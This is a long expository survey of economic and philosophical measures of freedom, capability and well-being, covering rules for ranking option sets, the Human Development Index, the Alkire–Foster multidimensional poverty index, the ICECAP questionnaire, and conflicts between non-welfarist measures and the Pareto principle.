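Sen objected that a set of three options that are "bad", "awful" and "dismal" does not offer as much freedom as a set of three that are "great", "terrific" and "wonderful". He also rejected No choice, the axiom that all single-option sets offer equal freedom. Suppose one person can only walk home and another can only hop home on one leg. Neither has a choice, but Sen thought it absurd to say that they have the same effective freedom, because people want to walk, not hop.

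Another objection is that the axioms ignore how similar options are. By No choice, {blue car} ∼ {train}. If a red car of the same model is added to both sets, Independence gives {red car, blue car} ∼ {red car, train}. But someone who already has a red car gains much more from a train service than from a second car in another colour. This objection does not depend on the quality of the options, so it would hold even if everyone liked cars and trains equally.

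### Judging a set by its best option

The simplest way to deal with awful options is to return to consumer theory and rank sets by their best element, a method economists call *indirect utility*. This brings the person's preferences back in, so the three great options rank above the three awful ones. But the method gives freedom no value of its own. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. The method ranks a wide range of careers that includes engineering no higher for her than engineering alone.

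Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rules that rank sets by both the quality and the number of their options. One rule compares the best options first and counts only to break ties, so it ranks {great} above {bad, awful}. Another counts first, so it ranks {bad, awful} higher. Under the first rule, freedom has some value of its own, but not much, and good and bad options add to it equally. Adding "awful" to {great} increases freedom as much as adding "wonderful" does.

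Sen preferred to compare sets by pairing their options. Under his rule, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if each option in B has its own partner in A that is at least as good. This ranks a set of three great options above a set of three awful ones, but leaves {great} and {bad, awful, dismal} unranked. Foster calculates that with five options in strict order of preference, the rule leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided. He also considers rules that combine the quality and number of options ad hoc unless someone explains why options a person will never choose should matter.

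### Not knowing what one will want

One explanation is that people do not know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and an option from it later. As Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate the idea, someone who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak for dinner may want to keep both available. Sadowski writes the value of a set in Kreps's theory as

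V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) maxₓ∈A uₛ(x),

where s is a possible future taste, μ(s) is its probability, and uₛ(x) is the utility of option x to someone with that taste. Suppose she is equally likely to want steak or salad, and gets a utility of 10 from the dish she wants and 4 from the other. Either dish alone is worth 7, and both together are worth 10. If she were certain to want steak, adding salad would be worth nothing.

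To use this formula, an evaluator needs to know which tastes are possible, how likely they are and how strong. The extra options work like insurance, so freedom is still only a means to satisfaction. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy observe that in a body of work on ranking sets, the main reason given for valuing freedom of choice is that people do not know their own preferences.

Foster's version of the idea compares sets without using probabilities. One set offers at least as much *effective freedom* as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have. In his example, Kamala chooses among four films. From best to worst, she ranks them w, x, y, z when she is in the mood for dancing and z, y, x, w when she is in the mood for fights. Her two rankings disagree about every pair of films, yet {w, z} offers more effective freedom than {x, y} because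 it contains her favourite for either mood. If only one preference is possible, this method is the same as judging a set by its best option. If every preference is possible, it ranks one set above another only if the first contains the second.

If all preferences are equally likely, judging sets by how highly a person can expect to rank their best option gives the same ordering as counting options. Suppose there are 11 options in total and a person's ranking of them is random. A single option will on average be her sixth favourite, the best of two her fourth, and the best of three her third. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) adapts the counting index to procedures in which the outcome depends on several people's choices, and relates a participant's index to how highly she ranks the outcome when preferences are random.

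This makes it hard to tell from someone's choices whether she values freedom for its own sake. Suppose there are three options, and a person always picks the set with the most options. Kreps's formula fits her behaviour if she is equally likely to want each option, gets a utility of 3 from the one she wants, and gets nothing from the others. The value of a set is then the number of options in it. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove more generally that if a person always finds a set at least as good as any part of it, her preferences fit those of an extreme pessimist who is unsure of her future tastes. Her choices between sets will not reveal whether she has different reasons.

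### What a reasonable person might choose

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 to look beyond the person's own preferences to those a reasonable person might have in her position. They count an option as significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else in the set. A rotten apple adds nothing to freedom when the alternative is a good one, because choosing between them takes no judgement. A career that Jill would never choose may still add to her freedom, because another reasonable person in her position might choose it.

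Jones and Sugden found that this idea conflicts with No choice. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop. If adding a significant option increases freedom, then {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. By No choice, {hop} ∼ {walk}. If adding an insignificant option changes nothing, then {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself.

Pattanaik and Xu later counted only options that are best in their set for some reasonable preference. This rule can still give "bad", "awful" and "dismal" a score of three, because reasonable people may disagree about which is least bad. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, examines a rule that avoids this by combining the two sets being compared and counting how many options from each still matter in the combined set. Nobody would choose the awful options when the great ones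 are available, so the great options score three and the awful ones score zero.

But their rule can rank sets of options in a cycle. Suppose there are three bus routes that some people like. Nobody would use them if there were a train, but some people would still walk or ride a bike.

| Comparison | Options that still matter | Ranks higher |
|---|---:|---|
| Three buses against cycling and walking | 3 to 2 | Three buses |
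| Cycling and walking against the train | 2 to 1 | Cycling and walking |
| The train against three buses | 1 to 0 | The train |

Puppe and Xu show that their rule is transitive only under very restrictive conditions and take this as a sign that ranking sets by freedom requires more information.

Freedom can have value of its own under this approach, since adding options can make a set more valuable even if the person wants none of the new ones. But someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable. In one of Foster's scenarios, Jill's society considers engineering unsuitable for women and removes it from her options. An evaluator who takes the idea of a reasonable woman from that society will conclude that Jill has lost no freedom.

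### Counting differences instead of options

To account for similarity between options, Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000 dividing each set into the smallest possible number of groups of similar options and counting the groups. A red car, a blue car and a train then count as two options rather than three. However, the method requires an evaluator to treat any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees of similarity.

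Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, allowed for degrees of similarity. They measured the diversity of a set by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = Σ λ_A, over every attribute A that some member of S has,

where λ_A is the weight of attribute A and is never negative. Their main application was to endangered species. In the handbook chapter *Diversity*, they explain that whales and rhinoceroses are both mammals, so saving both preserves less diversity than the sum of their separate values. The same formula applies to ways of getting to work. Suppose privacy has a weight of 10, time to read has a weight of 8, and being red or being blue has a weight of 1. Both cars offer privacy, and the train offers time to read.

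| Options | Attributes | Diversity |
|---|---|---:|
| Red car, blue car | Privacy, red, blue | 12 |
| Red car, train | Privacy, red, time to read | 19 |
| All three | Privacy, red, blue, time to read | 20 |

The blue car adds 11 to a set that contains only the train, but 1 if the set also contains the red car. In general, an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it.

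The hard part is choosing the weights, because ten options have up to 1,023 possible attributes, one for each group of options that might have something in common. Comparing how different the options are two at a time would be much simpler, but Nehring and Puppe prove that this is generally enough only if the attributes fit together in certain ways. Pairwise comparison can fail, for example, if every two of three options share an attribute that the third lacks.

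A diversity measure can give freedom value of its own, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, who thought that choosing develops people's faculties and that a variety of ways of life is good for society. But it can also rank three dreadful jobs above three pleasant ones if the dreadful jobs are more varied. An evaluator can correct this by giving more weight to attributes people want, but she then relies on preferences again. Nehring and Puppe acknowledge that each weight can also be interpreted as reflecting the chance that someone will want that attribute later. Diversity is then valuable for the same reason as flexibility in Kreps's theory.

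Capability sets are even harder to rank, because they can contain infinitely many combinations of functionings. In 2004 Xu proposed comparing their volumes. Suppose one person can have up to 10 units of health or 4 of mobility, another can have up to 4 of health or 10 of mobility, and each can trade one for the other at a constant rate. Each set is a triangle with an area of 20, so the sets tie. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) argues that treating functionings symmetrically may be too restrictive when people consider some more important than others, and develops a related measure with subjective weights. The weights can make health count for more, but the evaluator again has to decide whose weights to use.

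### When more options make people worse off

Most of these rules never rank a set lower for gaining an option. Foster notes that a larger set is better for a person's well-being only if the burden of deciding does not outweigh the value of the extra option. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) offered shoppers in a California grocery shop a tasting of either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passers-by, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

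Later studies often failed to find this effect, which psychologists call *choice overload*. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, although the results varied widely. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) found overload more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they want to decide with little effort.

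Extra options are valuable in Kreps's theory also because people are unsure what they want. This is compatible with choice overload because Kreps assumes that people will know their tastes by the time they choose, whereas an overloaded shopper still doesn't. A patient who must choose a treatment today may therefore be better off with a short list, even if she would have welcomed a long one given a month to think. The evidence on overload concerns what options are worth to people, and does not show that a person with 24 jams to choose from is less free than a person with 6.

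### How much freedom, and what it is worth

The philosophers Ian Carter and Martin van Hees insist on this distinction between the amount of freedom and its value. On their view, the three awful options may offer as much freedom as the three great ones, but that freedom is less valuable. Sen replied to proposals of this kind that effective freedom cannot be separated from people's preferences. Part of this dispute is about the word "freedom", since both sides agree that a person is better off with the great options.

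In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter also argues that freedom has value as such, beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do. If he is right, it makes sense to ask how much freedom someone has overall, which nobody would need to know if only particular freedoms mattered, such as the freedom to worship or to travel. The philosopher Charles Taylor had made such totals look absurd in 1979 by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Albania might count as freer if traffic lights interfere with people many times a day and a ban on worship does so only occasionally. A defender of totals can answer that the ban, with the surveillance needed to enforce it, prevents far more combinations of actions than a red light. But the total then depends on how the evaluator divides life into separate actions, the same problem as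 in the example of the red and blue cars.

The reason an option is missing may also matter. A man may be unable to play professional football because he is not good enough, or because the state bars black players. The set of careers open to him is the same in both cases. Van Hees therefore compared what people are permitted to do with what is technically possible for them. Suppose one country has 10 possible careers and permits 8, while another has 4 and permits all of them. The first country has more permitted careers, but also more prohibited ones and a lower permitted share (80% compared with 100%). Van Hees gave axioms for ranking by each of these three figures. Ranking by prohibitions alone makes the second country freer, though its people have half as many careers to choose from. For Sen, famines show what such a measure leaves out, because people can starve without anyone violating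 their rights.

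## Measuring human development and poverty, 1990–2026

The rules for ranking sets of options have had little influence on official statistics. Agencies that wanted an alternative to national income mostly measured what people achieve, such as how long they live and whether their children go to school.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published the first Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched it, wanted a single number that could compete with national income for public attention. Sen helped him but had doubts, because he preferred to compare countries such as China and India using separate facts. By Sen's account, Haq persuaded him that readers would respect a table of many indicators but then go back to using national income.

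### How the Human Development Index works

The HDI covers health, education and living standards. For each indicator, UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum and records how far a country has moved from one to the other:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The Human Development Index uses the logarithm of income. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) explain that income is a proxy for capabilities that the other indicators don't measure, and that each extra dollar probably expands those capabilities by less than the one before.

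*Calculating the human development indices* describes the version that UNDP used before 2010, which measured knowledge by adult literacy and school enrolment, and living standards by GDP per person. UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three indices, so a high score in one dimension could fully make up for a low score in another. In 2010 it changed the education and income indicators and switched to the geometric mean:

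HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as a country with 0.7 in all three, but a lower geometric mean (0.62 instead of 0.7). The new formula therefore penalises uneven development.

Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives the Indian figures from the latest report, which describe 2025.

| Dimension | India's figures | Minimum and maximum | Index |
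|---|---|---|---:|
| Health | Life expectancy of 72.5 years | 20 and 85 | 52.5/65 = 0.808 |
| Education | 13 years of schooling expected for a child; 7.3 years on average for adults | 0 and 18; 0 and 15 | Mean of 0.722 and 0.487 = 0.604 |
| Income | $10,332 per person, adjusted for prices | $100 and $75,000 | ln(103.32)/ln(750) = 0.701 |

The geometric mean of these rounded figures is 0.699. UNDP's official value is 0.700, the lower limit of its "high human development" category, which India entered for the first time. Worldwide, the index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) calls this the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years.

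### What the index pays for a year of life

The HDI gives its three dimensions equal weight, but its formula also sets a trade-off between income and years of life. This table shows how much extra annual income per person would raise the HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy. The figures for Benin are for 2023, and the rich country is hypothetical.

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per person | Income equal to one more year of life | Share of income |
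|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benin | 60.8 | $3,806 | $360 | 9% |
| India | 72.5 | $10,332 | $950 | 9% |
| Rich country | 82 | $60,000 | $6,500 | 11% |

Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, published the best-known criticism of these exchange rates in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He calculated that under the 2010 index, an extra year of life was worth about $0.51 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's recorded income was $176 per person, barely above UNDP's minimum of $163, so its income index was close to zero. Because the HDI was now a geometric mean, a tiny rise in that income index raised the HDI as much as an extra year of life did. Before 2010, an extra year had been worth about 10% of income in any country below the income ceiling, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

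Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that the HDI does not put a price on life. In their view, a year of life is worth more dollars in a rich country because extra dollars add little to what people there can do.

This is a reasonable answer for Benin and India, where the exchange rate is a similar share of income. It works less well for Zimbabwe, where a year of life was worth less than 0.3% of income. UNDP has since lowered the minimum to $100, which would raise the Zimbabwean figure only to about $4. The reply also doesn't justify the exchange rate itself. Indian incomes rose by 60.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to IANS's *India's entry into high human development category* (2026). At that pace, about two years of growth would offset the effect on India's HDI of a one-year fall in life expectancy.

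Ravallion also thought that the index overvalued schooling. In India, one more year of schooling for the average adult raises the HDI by the same amount as nearly three more years of life expectancy, or about 29% more income. By many estimates, a year of schooling raises a person's earnings by around 10%. A capability theorist can answer that education is worth more than the wages it brings, but would still have to explain why a year of it is worth nearly three years of life.

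### What national averages hide

The HDI would be the same whether every adult in India had 7.3 years of schooling or half had 14.6 and the rest had none. For this reason, UNDP has also published an inequality-adjusted HDI since 2010, which reduces each dimension's index according to how unequally that dimension is distributed. The reduction depends on the gap between the arithmetic and geometric means. If half of a population has 4 years of schooling and half has 16, the arithmetic mean is 10 and the geometric mean is 8, so the index for schooling falls by 20%.

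Adjusting for inequality lowers India's HDI by 30%, to about 0.49. Inequality reduced the life expectancy component by 21.1% in 2015 but by only 15.1% in 2025, according to webindia123's *India enters high human development category for first time* (2026).

UNDP makes the adjustment one dimension at a time, often using different surveys. The result would be the same whether the people with the least schooling also died youngest or lived longest. Finding out who suffers several deprivations at once requires data on all of them for the same people.

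### The Alkire–Foster method

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a four-step method for using such data, published in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011).

1. Set a *deprivation cut-off* for each indicator, such as six years of schooling. Anyone below it is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's deprivation score is the total weight of the indicators in which she is deprived.
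3. Set a *poverty cut-off*, k. Anyone whose score is at least k is poor.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor, H, by the average score among the poor, A, which measures the intensity of their poverty. The index is M = H × A.

Suppose a village has four people, k is one third, and the weights are 0.3 for food, 0.3 for schooling, 0.2 for clean water, 0.1 for electricity and 0.1 for housing.

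| Person | Deprived in | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Asha | Food, water | 0.5 | Yes |
| Bilal | Schooling, electricity | 0.4 | Yes |
| Chidi | Water | 0.2 | No |
| Devi | Nothing | 0 | No |

Two of the four are poor, so H is 0.5. Their average score, the intensity, is 0.45, so the index is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. If Bilal also loses his clean water, his score rises to 0.6, which raises the intensity to 0.55 and the index to 0.275. H stays at 0.5, so an evaluator who only counted the poor would miss the change.

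The poverty cut-off has some odd effects. Giving Chidi clean water does not change the index, because it excludes the deprivations of people who are not poor. Giving Bilal electricity lowers his score from 0.4 to 0.3, which takes him below the cut-off and cuts the index from 0.225 to 0.125, even though he still has no schooling. A government that wanted to improve its figures quickly would therefore have an incentive to help people like Bilal, whose scores are just above the cut-off.

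### Global poverty with and without income

UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, which Alkire directs, have used this method since 2010 for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI). It has ten indicators in three equally weighted dimensions. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have a weight of 1/18. The poverty cut-off is one third.

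UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9%, are poor. More than half of the poor are children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the poverty rate is 51.4%. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people is 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began. The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) attributes part of the increase to population growth. The update also includes new surveys from 13 countries, so the increase does not measure change over a single year.

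The World Bank measures extreme poverty by income, counting people who live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for prices. By that standard, 10.5% of the world's population, or roughly 840 million people, was extremely poor in 2022. Mahapatra (2026), in *Overarching development deficit*, contrasts the decline in global poverty with the rise in the multidimensional count. But the income figure also depends on choices about measurement. The Bank's estimate for 2022 was 9.0% before it adopted new price data, surveys and poverty lines (Human Progress, *Global extreme poverty rate fell from 2022 to 2025*).

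The two measures can also differ within one country. In Vanuatu, 27.8% of people are multidimensionally poor, with an intensity of 42.1%, so the MPI is 0.117. UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) puts the share living on less than $3.00 a day at 19.5%. If both figures describe the same population, at least 8% of people are poor by the MPI but not by income. Another 26.5% have scores just below the poverty cut-off, so a slightly lower cut-off would make the gap much larger.

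Governments have adopted similar measures, beginning with Mexico in 2009 and Colombia in 2011. The World Bank also has one, which includes income as a dimension alongside education and basic services. *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents the measure's 11th edition.

### One index or many

Ravallion objected to the MPI as well. A child's death in the family has a weight of 1/6, the same as three living-standards indicators combined. He asked how anyone could treat it as equivalent to having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and owning no radio, telephone or bicycle. He called such composite indices "mashups" because their designers choose the components and weights without guidance from theory or established practice. He preferred to publish the indicators separately and combine them only where the weights had a good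 basis, such as market prices.

A composite score can conceal differences between countries. UNDP's Nature Relationship Index, which first appeared in the 2026 report, gives countries with low human development an average of 0.62 and those with very high human development 0.61. According to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, the scores are almost equal for different reasons: people in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and do less damage to the environment, while richer countries protect natural habitats better and offer more open public space in cities.

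Alkire and Foster replied in 2011 that separate indicators also lose information, because they don't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. Suppose one person in a village of four suffers all four possible deprivations, while in another village of four each person suffers a different one. Every indicator shows a rate of 25% in both villages. With equal weights and a cut-off of one third, the Alkire–Foster index is 0.25 in the first village and 0 in the second.

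This is a strong reason to collect data on all the deprivations from the same households, but a weaker reason to weight them. A statistician could instead report how many people suffer each combination of deprivations. But ten indicators produce 1,024 combinations, and a minister who wants to know whether poverty has fallen would still need some way to summarise them. Alkire and Maria Emma Santos also showed in 2014 that most comparisons between countries stay the same if one dimension gets half of the total weight. This does not settle Ravallion's question about the child's death, because weights can change which families count as poor even if the ranking of countries stays the same.

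Both indices apply the same weights to everyone, whatever people's priorities are. They also record achievements rather than options, so a family that could afford gas but prefers to cook with wood counts as deprived. This probably makes little difference for most very poor households, which have no such choice.

A more serious problem is that the MPI assesses households rather than individuals. It counts a household as deprived in years of schooling only if no member of eligible age has completed six years. A woman who never went to school is not counted as deprived in schooling if her husband completed six years. The index does not capture inequality between women and men in the same home, which was central to Sen's work on India.

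### Asking people what they can do

Some researchers have tried to measure capabilities directly by asking about them. Paul Anand and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand British adults in the 2000s with over 60 questions based on Nussbaum's list. Health economists needed something shorter, because they wanted to compare treatments and social care by their effects on people's lives as well as their health. Joanna Coast, Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and others developed the ICECAP questionnaires for this purpose. The version for adults, ICECAP-A, appeared in 2012 and has five items:

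- feeling settled and secure
- love, friendship and support
- being independent
- achievement and progress
- enjoyment and pleasure

Each item has four levels, and most of the wording is about what a person can do or have. For example, the levels for independence range from being able to be completely independent to being unable to be independent at all. To set the weights, the researchers showed members of the British public descriptions of lives and asked them to pick the best and worst feature of each. Scores run from 0, for no capability on any item, to 1, for full capability on all five.

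Al-Janabi and colleagues (2013) asked people to think aloud as they filled in the questionnaire. Most could answer questions about their capabilities, but some reported what they did instead of what they could do. Later studies found that people complete the questionnaire easily and that scores are lower among those with poor health or little social support. The scores overlap only partly with standard health measures, so they add information. They tend to follow mental health more closely than physical health, which makes it harder to tell a lack of options from low mood.

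Adaptation to deprivation can also distort the answers, as it does in satisfaction surveys. A woman may report that she can "achieve and progress" only because she has never imagined doing anything else. Questions about specific facts, such as whether a person could get to a hospital within an hour, are less affected. But they cover much less of what ICECAP is meant to measure, since no such fact shows whether a person can have love and friendship.

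## Conflicts with unanimous preference, 1979–2013

One more year of schooling for the average adult raises India's HDI as much as an income increase of about 29%. If every Indian preferred 25% more income to the extra year of school, the index would still rank the schooling higher, and a government that followed it would choose the option that everyone likes less. Welfarists see such cases as the strongest objection to measures that do not rely on utility. Economists and legal scholars have proved that these cases are hard to avoid.

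### Why indifference leads to welfarism

Blackorby and colleagues derived welfarism from Pareto indifference using a condition that links societies with different preferences. For a single society whose members' preferences are fixed, transitivity can replace that condition.

Each state has a list of utilities, one for each person, with higher numbers for states the person prefers. Suppose x and x′ have the same list, y and y′ have the same list, and x is at least as good as y.

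1. Everyone is indifferent between x and x′, so by Pareto indifference x′ is exactly as good as x. In the same way, y′ is exactly as good as y.
2. So x′ is as good as x, x is at least as good as y, and y is as good as y′.
3. By transitivity, x′ is at least as good as y′.

Replacing a state with another that has the same utilities therefore never changes the ranking, so only utilities matter. Conversely, a welfarist ranks two states with the same utilities equally, as Pareto indifference requires. Within one society, then, a transitive ranking obeys Pareto indifference exactly when it is welfarist.

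Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, illustrate this conflict using the view that the punishment should fit the crime. Two legal systems could give everyone the same utility even though punishments always fit the crime in one and never do in the other. Anyone who holds the view must prefer the first system and so reject Pareto indifference. They may not mind, because nobody in either system would rather live in the other.

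### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Kaplow and Shavell proved that any non-welfarist method that gives each state a score must sometimes rank one state above another even when everyone prefers the second. Their proof assumes that the score is continuous in at least one good that everybody wants, meaning that a small enough change in the amount of that good changes the score only slightly.

Suppose everyone has a utility of 50 under each of two legal systems, and punishments fit the crime only in the first. An evaluator scores each system by its average utility and adds 2 points if punishments fit the crime, so the scores are 52 and 50. If everyone in the second system then receives a little more income, raising each person's utility to 51, everyone prefers the second system. Its score is now 51, so the evaluator still chooses the first. A smaller bonus for fitting punishments would not remove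 the conflict. Because the score is continuous, a small enough increase in income would still make everyone prefer the second system while leaving its score below the first's.

In a reply to critics published under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) list the views they had in mind, including rewarding merit, taxing people in similar positions alike, and judging policies by people's capabilities instead of their utilities. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote that their article posed a "devastating question" for all non-welfarist values.

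### When one person has more of everything

The conflict with unanimous preference remains even if an evaluator makes only the easiest comparisons, those in which one person has more of every good, or of every functioning, than another. Rawls and Sen both thought that she needs no weights to judge that the person with more is better off.

Suppose Ida and Jan hold bundles of two goods, a and b. Ida values a bundle at 3a + b, and Jan values it at a + 3b.

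| State | Ida's bundle | Jan's bundle | Worth to Ida | Worth to Jan |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| x | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 13 | 13 |
| y | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | 11 | 11 |
| y with the holders swapped | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 17 | 17 |

Ida and Jan both prefer x to y. But if they swapped bundles in y, both would have one more unit of each good than in x, so the swapped state is better than x. An evaluator who looks only at the bundles and treats Ida and Jan alike must rank y equal to the swapped state, because the two states contain the same bundles. She must therefore rank y above x, even though Ida and Jan both prefer x.

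The trouble remains if she cares who holds which bundle. Suppose she accepts that whoever has more of both goods is better off, and that each person's own preferences settle which bundle makes that person better off. Then:

- Jan with (5, 2) is better off than Ida with (4, 1), because he has more of both goods.
- Ida is better off with (4, 1) than with (2, 5), because she prefers it.
- Ida with (2, 5) is better off than Jan with (1, 4), because she has more of both goods.
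- Jan is better off with (1, 4) than with (5, 2), because he prefers it.

Together, these judgements imply that Jan with (5, 2) is better off than himself with (5, 2). Fleurbaey proved that, under mild conditions, the two ideas are compatible only if everyone ranks the bundles the same way. He explains that a person can have a lot of everything in proportions that suit her badly. Ida would exchange her bundle, (2, 5), for (4, 0), which is worth 12 to her. Jan values (4, 0) at only 4, far below the 13 he gets from his smaller bundle, (1, 4). So it is doubtful that Ida is better off than Jan just because she has more.

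Gibbard noticed the conflict in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979). In 2003 Fleurbaey and Trannoy found that it also affects redistribution. Many egalitarians would accept that if one person has more of every good than another, a transfer from the first to the second is an improvement, as long as the giver still has more of every good afterwards. The next table, with invented figures, shows how this principle can lead to a state that both people like less.

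| Step | Ida's bundle | Jan's bundle | Worth to Ida | Worth to Jan |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | (4, 9) | (1, 8) | 21 | 25 |
| Ida has more of both goods and gives Jan one unit of a | (3, 9) | (2, 8) | 18 | 26 |
| Each exchanges their bundle for one they like equally well | (5, 3) | (8, 6) | 18 | 26 |
| Jan now has more of both goods and gives Ida one unit of b | (5, 4) | (8, 5) | 19 | 23 |

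Both transfers count as improvements, and the exchange between them makes no difference to anyone. The last state should therefore be better than the first, but Ida and Jan both prefer the first.

Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, showed that Sen's "intersection approach", which accepts only comparisons on which all plausible weights agree, is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. Leaving disputed comparisons unranked does not remove the conflict, because it arises from undisputed ones, such as (5, 2) against (4, 1), where the first is higher under any positive weights.

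A capability theorist also cannot avoid the conflict by ignoring preferences and using each community's norms instead. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a similar tension for any evaluator who gives even minimal weight to differences between people's evaluations or between communities' norms. If one community cares more about literacy and another more about mobility, the two communities can replace Ida and Jan in the example.

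Measuring options instead of bundles reduces the problem but does not remove it. If Ida and Jan are each free to keep less of either good than their bundles contain, their sets of options produce the same cycle. Fleurbaey grants that a badly composed set of options is less bad than a badly composed bundle, since the person can still choose, but he asks why people should have no say in what their options include.

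### Overruling unanimous preferences

A non-welfarist can accept these results and give up the Pareto principle. Those who prefer the tax to the torture in Sen's example already reject the indifference version of the principle, but Kaplow and Shavell's argument makes their position harder to defend. Suppose both people also receive a small gift with the torture, which raises their utilities from 8 and 10 to 8.1 and 10.1. Someone who still ranks the tax higher now overrides the victim's preference as well as the sadist's.

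The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), who defends fairness against Kaplow and Shavell, does not want fairness to override a unanimous preference. In his view, Dworkin and Harsanyi had good reasons to disregard malicious preferences when satisfying them hurts somebody. But if everyone prefers a change, nobody has to make a sacrifice for anyone else, so nobody needs to justify a claim against another person. This argument is strong where people may waive the right at stake, but weaker where an evaluator has reason to distrust the preferences, as with a woman who has learned from deprivation to want very little.

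Chang also doubts that the conflict would arise often. Kaplow and Shavell count people's moral views as part of their utility, so a single person who always prefers the fairer option prevents unanimity against it. A society of millions almost certainly includes such a person. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how often fairness and unanimity conflict, though an evaluator still has to say what she would do if they did.

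### Doing without continuity

An evaluator can also avoid the conflict by keeping the Pareto principle and giving up continuity. She could rank legal systems by average utility and consider whether punishments fit the crime only to break ties. If everyone has a utility of 50 under two systems, she ranks the one with fitting punishments higher, but she reverses the ranking if everyone's utility under the other system rises to 50.001. She never rejects what everyone prefers, yet she is not a welfarist, because she uses a fact other than utility.

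In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) defended their assumptions as requirements of logical consistency. They objected that without continuity, the smallest saving in administrative costs could outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang (2000) replied in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* that this happens only when everyone would agree to put up with the unfairness.

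He had also pointed out that leximin, which can be purely welfarist, makes the same kind of jump. It ranks utilities of (3, 9) above (3, 7), but (3.01, 7.01) above (3, 9). A condition that excludes leximin is demanding, and a welfarist who uses leximin cannot appeal to that condition against fairness.

Using fairness only as a tie-breaker gives it very little influence, so Chang proposed a method that gives it more. Under this method, everyone has a right to the fairest available option, and society may choose another option only if everybody prefers it. Suppose that fairness requires an equal division of wealth between two people, one of whom enjoys seeing the other poor. If the malice is strong enough, a utilitarian would give the malicious person more than half. Under Chang's method, the other person can insist on an equal share.

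Oddly, the method's ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose that in Sen's liberal paradox the book is in a language the lewd person cannot read. The prude then exercises his right not to read it, and nobody does. If the lewd person finds a dictionary, the prude would rather read the book himself than let the other enjoy it, so the method now ranks the prude's reading it above nobody's reading it. Kaplow and Shavell called such reversals absurd. Chang thinks they follow from taking waivable rights seriously, since people need to know the alternative before they decide whether to waive a right. That is convincing as an account of what society should choose, but less convincing as an account of how good each outcome is, because the prude's reading is the same event with or without a dictionary.

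### One society or many

In a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raised a different issue, the meaning of welfarism. They accepted the theorem for a society with one fixed set of preferences. But social choice theorists usually use the term in a stronger sense, which requires the same formula to turn utilities into a social ranking whatever preferences people have.

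The difference matters because, within one society, a utility number need only record which states a person finds equally good. An evaluator can convert these numbers into a measure of advantage in many ways, and she can choose the conversion after studying all of the person's preferences. If people's preferences were different, she would use a different conversion. She can therefore respect every unanimous preference, in every possible society, without asking how satisfied anyone is or comparing people's utility levels.

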